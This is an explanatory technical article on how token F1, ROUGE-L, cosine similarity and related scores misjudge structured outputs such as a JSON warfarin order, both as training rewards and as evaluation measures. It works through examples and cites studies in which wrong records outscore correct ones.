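# Similarity scores as rewards and evaluation measures for structured outputs: how reliable they are

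## What are structured outputs, and how do similarity scores grade them?

A structured output is an answer from a language model whose parts have fixed roles, such as a JSON record, a table, a tool call (a request that another program carries out) or an ordered plan. Companies use language models to turn invoices, medical notes and PDF files into structured outputs, which other software then stores or acts on. To check an output, developers often compare it with a reference, an answer assumed to be correct, and compute a similarity score, a number that is higher the more alike the two texts are. Evaluators use these scores to rank models, and developers also use them in reinforcement learning as rewards, the numbers a model is trained to increase.

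Most of these scores come from work on translation, summarisation and question answering, where many wordings can carry the same meaning. A record leaves far less room. Take a medication order in JSON, a text format that pairs keys with values:

```json
{"patient":"Ana Ruiz","drug":"warfarin","dose_mg":2.5,"steps":["check INR","give dose","record time"]}
```

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the nurse checks the INR, a blood test that measures this effect, before giving the dose. Each single value in the record is a leaf value, and the sequence of keys or positions that leads to it is its path. The path `dose_mg` leads to 2.5, and `steps[0]`, the first position in the list, leads to "check INR". The record has six leaf values. Word-based scores compare units called tokens. If brackets, quotes, colons, commas and spaces separate tokens and numbers stay whole, the record has 14 tokens: patient,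 Ana, Ruiz, drug, warfarin, dose_mg, 2.5, steps, check, INR, give, dose, record and time. This split is a convention, and a tokeniser that cut 2.5 at its decimal point would produce 15 tokens.

### What makes a structured output correct

A structured output must have valid syntax, but it is correct only when the program or person using it gets the right value in the right place. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extracted JSON records from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. Each record had to fit a schema, a list of the keys and value types it must contain. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of leaf values exactly right. Both figures are averages that give harder schemas more weight. The team's company appears to have its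 own model in the ranking, so I would treat the order of the models with some caution, though this doesn't cast doubt on the gap between valid and correct outputs. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from PDF files, reports a wider gap in one subject area, where models produced valid JSON 90% of the time but passed only 12.5% of the time.

The right place for a value depends on the task. The order of keys in a JSON object carries no meaning, so a record that lists the drug before the patient is still correct. But the order of items in a list may matter a great deal. Singh and colleagues compare list items position by position, so a correct value in the wrong position scores zero. They chose this rule with receipts and timelines in mind. It suits the three steps of the warfarin order but would be too harsh for a list of allergies.

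Four kinds of error can make such a record wrong:

| Error | What is wrong | Example in the warfarin record |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | A wrong quantity | `dose_mg` holds 25 |
| Entity | A wrong name or identifier | `drug` holds the name of another medicine |
| Structural | A right value in the wrong place | `patient` holds "warfarin" and `drug` holds "Ana Ruiz" |
| Ordering | Right items in the wrong sequence | "give dose" comes before "check INR" |

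### Ranking models and training them

In an evaluation, a developer runs several models on the same test set and compares their average scores. In training, the scores also change the model's later outputs. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a cycle in which the platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a grader and uses those scores as rewards to update the model. The same grader then scores the updated model's outputs, so any systematic mistake in the scores affects what the model learns to write.

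A common method for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. For one prompt, the model produces a group of $n$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

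The update makes tokens more probable if they come from answers with a positive advantage and less probable if they come from answers with a negative one, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. Implementations differ slightly. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples eight answers per question, divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ inside the square root, and adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. With eight answers, using $n-1$ shrinks every advantage by about 6%.

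Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.354, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92 produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a gap of 0.01 between two near-perfect scores can affect training as strongly as the gap between a failure and a success. If all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

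### How the scores work

Exact match is the strictest comparison. For an output $y$, a reference $y^*$ and a normalising step $N$,

$$\mathrm{EM}(y,y^*) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N(y)=N(y^*)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For short text, $N$ usually converts letters to lower case and strips punctuation. For JSON, it can sort the keys so that their order has no effect. Exact match can also be applied to each leaf separately. Singh and colleagues report the share of the reference's paths at which the output holds exactly the same value. An output of "United States" where the reference has "American" still scores zero on that leaf.

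Token F1 counts shared words. Let $c$ be the number of tokens that the output and the reference have in common, $m$ the number of tokens in the output and $n$ the number in the reference. Precision is the share of output tokens that appear in the reference, recall is the share of reference tokens that appear in the output, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P=\frac{c}{m}, \qquad R=\frac{c}{n}, \qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{m+n}$$

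If the reference is "American" and the output is "American film director", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5, while exact match would be 0. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either is low, and a model cannot get a high score by listing every possibly relevant word. Wan and colleagues compute F1 over sets, which count each distinct token once, while other implementations count repetitions. The 14 tokens of the warfarin record all differ, so the choice has no effect there unless an output repeats a token. Neither version uses token order.

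The longest common subsequence (LCS) brings order in. It is the longest list of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A computer finds its length by dynamic programming, that is, by solving the problem for short beginnings of the two texts and building up. Let $L(i,j)$ be the LCS length for the first $i$ tokens of the output, $x_1,\dots,x_i$, and the first $j$ tokens of the reference, $z_1,\dots,z_j$. Then

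$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i=0 \text{ or } j=0\\ L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if } x_i=z_j\\ \max\{L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the last tokens of the two texts match, they extend the longest common subsequence of the tokens before them. When they differ, at least one of them can't end the common subsequence, so the procedure drops each in turn and keeps the longer result. The answer for the full texts is $L(m,n)$.

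ROUGE-L, a score from research on summarisation, puts this length in the place of the unordered overlap:

$$P_L=\frac{L(m,n)}{m}, \qquad R_L=\frac{L(m,n)}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2P_LR_L}{P_L+R_L}=\frac{2L(m,n)}{m+n}$$

Some versions of ROUGE-L give recall more weight, but *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports the F1 form above. The sequences a b c d and a c b d contain the same four tokens, so their token F1 is 1. Their longest common subsequence has three tokens (a b d or a c d), so their ROUGE-L is 0.75.

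Cosine similarity does not compare words directly. A neural network first converts each text into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, and cosine similarity compares the directions of the output's vector and the reference's vector. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The network has learned to place texts with related meanings close together, so a paraphrase can score well even if it shares no words with the reference. Two embedding models can give the same pair different scores.

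Three other measures are common. BLEU calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, then combines these shares and penalizes outputs that are too short. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. BERTScore pairs each token's embedding with the most similar one in the other text and computes precision, recall and F1 from the pairs' cosine similarities.

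All of these scores can be computed on the whole output as one string or on each leaf separately. Singh and colleagues compute token F1 on each leaf. At each path in the reference, they compare the output's value with the reference value, counting a missing path as zero, and then average the results. Computing token F1 on the flattened text instead discards the paths.

### False positives and false negatives

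A false positive is a wrong answer that is accepted or scored high, and a false negative is a right answer that is rejected or scored low. An inversion is a pair of answers to the same question in which the wrong one scores higher than the right one. With a continuous score, the numbers of false positives and false negatives depend on a cut-off, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

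Exact match is prone to marking acceptable answers wrong. In *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier training method for models that answer questions about images. By exact match, the method had corrected 4,131 answers. In 72.3% of those cases, the original answer already contained an acceptable answer, and the method had mainly changed its form, for instance from "Tea cups" to "Cups".

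Scores that give partial credit can also misgrade answers. Wan and colleagues compared token F1 with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 question–answer pairs and found that F1 was sometimes too low and sometimes too high. "Trojans" scored zero against the reference "the Trojan side", and some wrong answers scored high because they shared most of their words with the reference.

### Who uses similarity scores, and why

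Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, trained a small language model to write poems and summarise council meetings with a reward made of two of the scores above:

$$r_{\text{sim}} = 0.6\,F_1 + 0.4\,\text{ROUGE-L}$$

One similarity reward, $r_{\text{sim}}$, gives token F1 a weight of 0.6 and ROUGE-L a weight of 0.4. The sequences a b c d and a c b d contain the same tokens in a different order, so they would earn 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. For a dataset of reasoning problems that required a set output format, the reward was $0.35\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.65\,r_{\text{sim}}$, which gives token F1 39% of the total weight and ROUGE-L 26%. The training method modifies GRPO by weighting answers according to the exponential of their reward, and it was compared with ordinary GRPO using the same similarity reward. These tasks involve free text, but the similarity formula accepts any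 two strings, including two JSON records. Token F1 is also commonly used alone. Wan and colleagues cite seven earlier projects that used it to train agents that search the web and answer questions.

Similarity rewards are also used to train models that produce structured outputs. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts document pages into structured text. Its reward scores the content by edit-distance similarity and uses a separate term for the location of each element on the page. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), another document parser, receives zero reward for output that is truncated or fails to parse as JSON, and a graded similarity score for valid output. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write database queries. The main reward comes from running the query and comparing the results,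 and a smaller one comes from BLEU against the reference query. The paper acknowledges that its text-based terms compete with the goal of a query that returns the right answer.

The unit of comparison matters as much as the formula. *Agents-K1* (2026) assigns 70% of its reward to an F1 score that compares whole entities with their types, or whole relations between two entities, rather than tokens, so half of a name earns no credit. *PROGRM* (2025) looks for the steps that successful attempts have in common by applying a modified LCS to the sequences of actions an agent takes in a phone app. This version uses weighted matches instead of strict equality and divides by the length of the shorter sequence.

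Embedding similarity is also used both as a reward and as an evaluation measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses cosine similarity as its main training signal for free text. A score at or below a threshold $\tau$ gives no reward, and a higher score $s$ gives a reward of $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) graded repair actions that a model wrote in a fixed format for car warranty claims. Among nine automatic measures, cosine similarity had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, 0.73 against 0.58 for BLEU, and they treated a cosine of 0.77 or more as a sign of a correct answer. A correlation of 0.73 over the whole set of answers still allows individual wrong repairs to score above that cut-off.

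Commercial platforms have the same tools built in. OpenAI's text graders include fuzzy matching, BLEU, ROUGE and cosine similarity, though cosine similarity is available only for evaluation. OpenAI describes these graders as useful for open-ended text. Microsoft recommends its version for cases "where exact match is too strict".

Similarity scores are appealing partly because they take little computation. Filling the LCS table for two 14-token records takes 196 small steps, while a language model acting as judge has to read every answer, and Wan and colleagues generate 512 answers per batch. A similarity score also requires only a reference. The SPARQL reward depends on a working database that can run each query, and many tasks have no such check.

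Similarity scores also give partial credit. A record with five of its six leaf values right scores zero on whole-record exact match, the same as an empty record. Under GRPO, a group of eight such records would get equal exact-match rewards and produce no update, whereas a similarity score can give them different rewards and so produce one.

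## Why can a wrong record score higher than a right one on word overlap?

Token F1 and ROUGE-L count every matching token equally. How much a mistake lowers the score depends on how many tokens it changes and, for ROUGE-L, how many it moves, but not on what the change means. If the second step of the warfarin order reads "administer dose" instead of "give dose", the nurse still gives the medicine. If it reads "skip dose", the patient misses the medicine. Both versions change one token out of 14, so they get the same score.

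### What one wrong token costs

Let the output and the reference both have $n$ tokens, and let the output replace one of them with a token that occurs nowhere in the reference. Then $c = n-1$ and $m = n$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2(n-1)}{n+n}=1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The other $n-1$ tokens keep their order, so the longest common subsequence also has $n-1$ tokens and ROUGE-L is $1-1/n$ as well. With $k$ replaced tokens, both scores are $1-k/n$. One wrong token gives a score of 0.93 for the 14-token warfarin record, 0.99 for a 100-token record and 0.999 for a 1,000-token record. A wrong dose is just as dangerous in the longest record as in the shortest, but it lowers the score by about one-seventieth as much.

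The formula holds in real evaluation data. In two examples from Wan and colleagues, one answer gives a director's birthday as June 16, 1909 instead of June 16, 1911, and another names an illustrator as Laurel McGraw Wagner instead of Lauren McGraw Wagner. Each answer has one wrong token out of three, so its F1 is 0.67. Three-token answers are close to the best case for F1, because a single error still removes a third of the score.

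Other scores that average over many parts dilute errors in the same way. In *ParseBench-2*, a test of programs that convert document pages into text and tables, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 459-cell table that had ten wrong numbers but still got 98.7 points out of 100 on the table score from the benchmark's first version. They argue that any error that can mislead a reader, such as a changed amount, should lower the score by at least ten points however long the page is. Token F1 falls that much for a single wrong token only when $1/n \geq 0.1$, that is, in records of ten tokens or fewer, and the warfarin record is longer than that.

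Adding or dropping a token lowers F1 by about half as much as replacing one. If the output drops a token, F1 is $2(n-1)/(2n-1)$, or $1-1/(2n-1)$. If it adds one, F1 is $2n/(2n+1)$, or $1-1/(2n+1)$. This can produce an inversion, because one short added word can reverse an instruction. "Give no dose" adds one token to the warfarin record and scores 0.97, while the harmless "administer dose" replaces one and scores 0.93.

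### The floor from the key names

Four of the record's 14 tokens are key names: `patient`, `drug`, `dose_mg` and `steps`. Developers usually put the keys in the prompt, so a model can copy them without reading the source document. If it then fills in ten wrong value tokens, the keys still match, and both scores are 4/14, or 0.29. A model that copies the keys of a record with $K$ key tokens and $V$ value tokens scores at least $K/(K+V)$, as long as the wrong values have the same length as the right ones.

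Lists of records can raise the score that comes from keys alone, because the keys repeat with each item. For example, if each prescription in a list has the keys `patient`, `drug` and `dose_mg` and four value tokens, such as Ana, Ruiz, warfarin and 2.5, then three tokens in seven are keys, and a list with every value wrong scores 0.43. Wan and colleagues count each distinct token only once, which lowers this score for long lists but can hide errors. Doses of 5, 5 and 2.5 mg contain the same distinct tokens as doses of 5, 2.5 and 2.5 mg, so getting one patient's dose wrong doesn't lower the score.

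### Scoring the warfarin record

The table shows how variants of the record score against the original, using the 14-token split. A rewording of the steps counts as correct if a nurse would act on it the same way.

| Output | Verdict | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma missing after the patient's name | Wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patient and drug values swapped | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| First two steps reversed | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.86 |
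| "give no dose" | Wrong | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Warfarin changed to heparin | Wrong | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dose changed to 25 | Wrong | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Patient field missing | Wrong | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All values wrong | Wrong | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Drug listed before patient | Right | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Dose written as 2.50 | Right | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Patient field moved to the end | Right | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| "measure INR", "administer dose", "note time" | Right | 0.79 | 0.79 |
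| Keys in reverse order | Right | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Token F1 depends only on which tokens occur, so changing their order or placement doesn't affect the score. The 14 tokens can be arranged in 14!, or about 87 billion, orders, and all of them score 1.00. One order makes warfarin the patient and Ana Ruiz the drug, and another has the nurse give the dose before checking the INR.

ROUGE-L does respond to order, but its penalty depends on how much text moved. Reversing the keys puts every pair of fields in the opposite order from the reference, so a common subsequence can include tokens from only one field. The longest field, `steps`, has seven tokens, so the record scores 7/14 although it is entirely correct. Swapping the patient and the drug leaves 12 of the 14 tokens in a common order and lowers the score by only 0.14. *AgenticIE* (2025), which extracts records from regulatory documents, recommends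 ROUGE-L for longer fields with reordered content. That may work when two clauses of a sentence trade places, but ROUGE-L penalises harmless reordering heavily when it is used to score whole records.

Moving a field can lower the score more than deleting it. If a block of $k$ tokens moves past a longer stretch of text, the longest common subsequence loses those $k$ tokens and ROUGE-L is $1-k/n$. If the block is deleted, the output also gets shorter, and ROUGE-L is $2(n-k)/(2n-k) = 1-k/(2n-k)$, which is higher. Moving the three-token patient field to the end gives 0.79, while leaving it out gives 0.88, even though the record then names no patient. Edit distance has the same weakness. Doulcet and colleagues scored a page with a moved sidebar at 63.8 by edit-distance similarity and the same page without the sidebar at 81.9. The move lowered the score by 36.2 points, twice the 18.1 points for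 the deletion, because edit distance counts moved text as both a deletion and an insertion.

The missing comma gets full marks because separators aren't tokens in this split, although a JSON parser would reject the record. Parsing the output before scoring it catches that error, but a misplaced separator can also leave a file that parses with values in the wrong columns. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-BiEval*, describe a model that wrote a balance of 20,590.90 into a CSV file, a table format in which commas separate the columns. The comma split the number in two and pushed every later value one column to the right. The output scored 0.957 on BLEU but only 0.566 on a measure that compared each value together with its position.

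### What deleting punctuation does to a dose

Many evaluations normalise both texts before comparing them. *Rank4Gen* (2026) lists the usual steps, which come from SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. These steps convert the text to lower case, delete all punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapse repeated spaces. For short English answers, this mostly removes differences that don't matter.

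Deleting punctuation can remove a decimal point from a record. Suppose the program flattens the warfarin record into text with spaces between keys and values, then deletes the punctuation. `dose_mg` becomes dosemg, and 2.5 becomes 25. An output with a dose of 25 mg, ten times too much, then has the same tokens as the reference and scores 1.00 on both F1 and ROUGE-L. If an output gives the correct dose as 2.50, the dose becomes 250 and the output scores 0.93.

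Exact match makes the same mistake if it uses the same normalisation. It accepts the overdose and rejects 2.50. Because $N(25)=N(2.5)$, no comparison made after normalisation can distinguish the two doses. Some numbers happen to remain distinct. For example, 0.5 becomes 05, which still differs from 5.

Some punctuation in a number affects its value, while the rest only makes it easier to read. When Doulcet and colleagues graded errors on forms by severity, they put an amount of 52,287.47 written as 5228747 in the most serious class, but treated 28,898.28 written as 28898.28 as harmless. A score that deletes all punctuation before comparing the text misses both differences.

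The spacing of the JSON also affects the score. The compact version of the warfarin record has no spaces after its colons and commas, so deleting the punctuation joins neighbouring words and leaves only five tokens, one of which is "ruizdrugwarfarindosemg25stepscheck". Changing warfarin to heparin then lowers the score by a fifth instead of a fourteenth, although the two versions contain the same data.

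Some programs replace punctuation with a space instead, including rouge-score, the Python library that *AgenticIE* uses. The dose 2.5 then becomes two tokens, 2 and 5, and no longer matches 25. But token F1 ignores order, so 5.2 mg scores 1.00 against 2.5 mg. Numbers with thousands separators are split too. Wan and colleagues report an F1 of zero for the correct answer "56,000" against the reference "56000". They describe their normalisation as removing punctuation, but deleting the comma would have produced a perfect match, so their program probably replaced it with a space. In speech recognition, *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) reports that a perfect transcript of "It's 12:25" got a word error rate of 66% because one version of the sentence ended in "1225" and the other in "12 25".

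Deleting articles causes a rarer version of the same problem. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of nutrition questions in Indonesian, used the SQuAD steps, which turn "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so the two counted as an exact match. A standalone "a" appears in 67 of the 911 reference answers. The next version of its scoring program will not delete articles.

### Why no threshold can repair an inversion

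A developer might accept that the scores are imperfect and look for a good cut-off. Suppose a right answer scores $s_r$, a wrong answer to the same question scores $s_w$, and $s_r < s_w$. The developer accepts every answer that scores at least $\tau$. There are three cases:

- If $\tau \le s_r$, both answers pass, including the wrong one.
- If $s_r < \tau \le s_w$, only the wrong answer passes.
- If $\tau > s_w$, both answers fail, including the right one.

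With ROUGE-L, the correct record with reversed keys scores 0.50 and the wrong heparin record scores 0.93, so no cut-off $\tau$ accepts the first and rejects the second. A cut-off between the two scores misjudges both records, and any other cut-off misjudges one. Squaring or rescaling the score doesn't help, because any increasing function keeps the two records in the same order. The argument doesn't depend on tokens, so it also applies to cosine similarity whenever that score ranks a wrong answer above a right one. GRPO uses no cut-off, but it would give the wrong record the larger advantage.

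Combining the two scores doesn't solve the problem either. The correct record that lists the drug before the patient and the wrong record with the patient and drug values swapped both have a token F1 of 1.00 and a ROUGE-L of 12/14. Any formula that uses only these two scores must give both records the same result. The mixed reward that Hernandez and colleagues used gives each 0.94.

A cut-off of exactly 1 on ROUGE-L would reject every wrong record in the table except the one with the missing comma, but it would also reject all five right records. ROUGE-L reaches 1 only when the two token sequences are identical, so this cut-off is equivalent to exact match on tokens.

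Score cut-offs work better when wrong answers differ from the reference in many more tokens than right answers do. In free text, they may not. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives an Apollo 11 example in which a factually wrong answer repeats most of the reference's phrases and gets a higher ROUGE score than a correct paraphrase. Extracted records may be even harder, because a record with one or two wrong values stays close to the reference. The best model in the test by Singh and colleagues got about four in five leaf values right.

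A cut-off also doesn't carry over well from one kind of output to another. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts answers to factual questions as correct if their ROUGE score is at least 0.3. One of its questions is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is just "1813". A correct 12-word sentence ending in this date shares one token with the reference and scores 2/13, or 0.15, so it fails. Lowering the cut-off to 0.15 would let it pass, but would also accept a warfarin record with every value wrong, since matching key names alone give that record a score of 0.29.

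### Would weights or values-only scoring help?

An evaluator doesn't have to weight all tokens equally. *LLMStructBench* (2026), for example, gives key names a low weight in its score because a wrong value can silently corrupt the software that uses it.

Scoring only the values removes the floor. The warfarin record then has ten tokens, and changing the drug to heparin lowers the score by 0.10 instead of 0.07. But without keys, the correct record that lists the drug first and the wrong record with swapped values both become "warfarin, Ana, Ruiz, 2.5" and so on, so they must get the same score. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) avoids this by reporting two figures, the share of reference values that appear anywhere in the output and the share that appear at the correct path. A gap between them means that some values are misplaced.

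Weighting tokens can correct some inversions. If the output replaces a token of weight $w$ with another of the same weight, and the tokens of each text have a total weight of $W$, the weighted F1 is $1-w/W$. Suppose drug names and numbers weigh 5 and all other tokens weigh 1. The total weight is 22, so the heparin record scores 17/22, or 0.77, and the right record, with three reworded steps, now scores higher at 19/22, or 0.86. Swapping values still doesn't lower the score, because both texts contain the same tokens with the same weights.

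Scoring leaf by leaf, as Singh and colleagues do, solves the placement problem. If the patient and drug are swapped, two of the six leaves score zero, and key order has no effect. The table compares these approaches. Its last column weights the drug and dose leaves at 5 each and the other four at 1 each.

| Output | Verdict | Values only | Weighted tokens | Leaf by leaf | Leaf by leaf, weighted |
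|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin changed to heparin | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Dose changed to 25 | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Patient and drug values swapped | Wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| First two steps reversed | Wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Keys in reverse order | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three steps reworded | Right | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

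Only the last column, which combines paths and weights, puts both right records above all four wrong ones, so the reply has some force in this small table. But the margin is thin, and other errors can still outscore a right record. If the patient is Eva Ruiz instead of Ana Ruiz, the name shares one of its two tokens with the reference, and the record scores 0.96, above the reworded right record. A developer can fix this by giving the patient leaf more weight as well. But "skip dose" and "administer dose" each share one of their two tokens with "give dose", so both score 0.5 at the same path, and no choice of leaf weights can separate them.

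A wrong identifier also earns partial credit within a leaf if the scoring program splits it into parts. *AgenticIE* points out that one wrong character makes a product code unusable, yet it scores such fields with BLEU and ROUGE-L as well as exact match. Its ROUGE-L library splits text at hyphens, so DP-2041-08 would score 0.67 when the correct code is DP-2041-07.

Weighting has even less effect in long documents, because $W$ grows with the text. Doulcet and colleagues built a text score that gives extra weight to numbers, identifiers, units and words such as "not". In an insurance notice of 56 tokens, changing "30 days" to "60 days" lowered the score to 83.2, while plain token F1 would give 98.2. But on a page with 1,200 tokens, 100 of them with extra weight, one wrong number would lower their score by only about 1.6 points.

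Their remedy is a cap. The program lists the errors it finds, subtracts a penalty for each from 100, and lets the final score go no higher than the result. The first serious error costs ten points at any page length. To test this, they made single changes to correct pages and checked whether each score fell by the amount that their rules required. They summarised the results on a scale where 100 means full agreement with the rules:

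| Type of content | Weighted score alone | With the cap | Best outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52.2 | 88.5 | 29.5 |
| Tables | 50.0 | 87.8 | 58.2 |
| Forms | 20.4 | 97.2 | 37.4 |

The team works for LlamaIndex, which sells document-parsing software. The team wrote the rules and tuned its scores on the same kinds of change, so its high totals are expected. The difference between the first two columns is more informative because the team designed both versions. Without the cap, the team's scores beat every outside measure on text, formatting and charts (the table omits the last two). They did worse than the best outside measure on tables, and worse than a plain F1 over exactly matching fields on forms. In a smaller comparison on two sample pages, ordinary word F1 ranked 26th of 31 text measures.

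*DROP* (2019), a reading-comprehension test with many numerical questions, uses an older and stricter version of this idea. It sets F1 to zero whenever the numbers in the answer and the reference disagree, whatever other words they share. On the warfarin record, this rule would catch the 25 mg dose but leave heparin at 0.93 and the swapped values at 1.00. A cap or a zero applies only to errors the program can detect. Doulcet and colleagues use word rules to detect changed negations, and a rule that matches "no" and "not" would catch "give no dose" but miss "skip dose".

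## Does cosine similarity notice a changed number, name or instruction?

A one-word edit that reverses an instruction often lowers the cosine similarity between embeddings less than a faithful rewording does. Word overlap gives "administer dose" and "skip dose" the same score against "give dose", because each changes one word. Embeddings could in principle separate them, because "give" is closer in meaning to "administer" than to "skip".

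### From many token vectors to one

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, computes a vector for each token based partly on the tokens around it, and then reduces these vectors to one. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) describe two common methods for this last step: averaging the token vectors, and using only the vector of a special token that the model adds to the text. The final vector has the same size however long the text is, and contains 384 numbers in the small models that Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tested in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*.

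A simplified calculation shows why averaging favours small edits. Suppose two texts have $n$ tokens each, every token vector has length 1, and tokens at different positions have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other. The output replaces $k$ tokens of the reference, and each new token has a cosine of $s$ with the one it replaces. The cosine between the two averages is then

$$\cos = 1-\frac{k(1-s)}{n\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}$$

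With $n=10$ and $\rho=0.3$, replacing one word with an unrelated one ($k=1$, $s=0.3$) gives a score of 0.98, while replacing eight words with close synonyms ($k=8$, $s=0.8$) gives 0.96. Each synonym lowers the score only slightly, but together the eight lower it more than the one unrelated word does. If all the different tokens are at right angles, so that $\rho$ and $s$ are both 0, the formula becomes $1-k/n$, which is the token F1 for the same edit.

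In real models, adding "not" can shift the vectors of all the words around it, so a model could learn to give a negated sentence a very different vector from the original. Some models do this much better than others.

### Same decision or opposite decision

Many programs compare the cosine of two texts with a fixed cut-off to decide whether they mean the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether the score can support that decision. The test crossed two factors, whether the second text keeps or reverses the decision in the first, and whether it shares many or few of its words. These examples illustrate the four combinations for the instruction "Give the dose after checking the INR":

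| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Give the dose after measuring the INR" | "Once the blood test is done, administer the medicine" |
| Opposite decision | "Skip the dose after checking the INR" | "Once the blood test is done, withhold the medicine" |

The two tasks were to judge whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Each task had ten starting texts, with one pair per text in each of the four cells, for a total of 80 pairs. Frias ran the pairs through nine configurations of seven embedding models.

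The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen same-decision pair scores higher than a randomly chosen opposite-decision pair. A value of 1 means the same-decision pair always scores higher, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always scores lower. Frias compared only pairs with similar overlap, so that differences in wording couldn't account for the result.

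All nine configurations separated high from low word overlap almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1.000. When separating texts by decision, their AUROCs ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The configuration used in a production system scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is close to chance. The two strongest configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90 when Frias compared complete reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words.

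Even a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable cut-off. The best cut-off for high-overlap pairs differed from the best one for low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, and a program with one fixed cut-off ignores this difference. Frias also tried five cut-offs between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of same-decision pairs accepted and the share of opposite-decision pairs rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. With these five cut-offs, its median was 0.525 and it never exceeded 0.700.

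Each model was tested on only ten pairs at each overlap level, so most of the confidence intervals at a single level include chance. One language model generated the pairs, all short software or clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. The wide spread between models is therefore better supported than any model's exact rank.

### A check that approved every edit

The production system included a check meant to catch rewritten instructions that had drifted from the original, which flagged any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, 30 of them written in a separate session without access to the first set or the code, and it caught none. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and the pair scored 0.9608.

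The check passed all 56 harmful edits, the lowest of which scored 0.832, far above the cut-off. It also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. A higher cut-off would hardly have helped, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the harmful edits. Even the best cut-off, chosen using the test answers, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second.

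Some kinds of edit were harder to detect than others:

| Edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation weakened, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An AUROC of 0.067 means that in about 93% of comparisons, the text with the wrong quantity scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did. This is the most worrying row for anyone grading medication orders, although it comes from one embedding model and a small number of edits.

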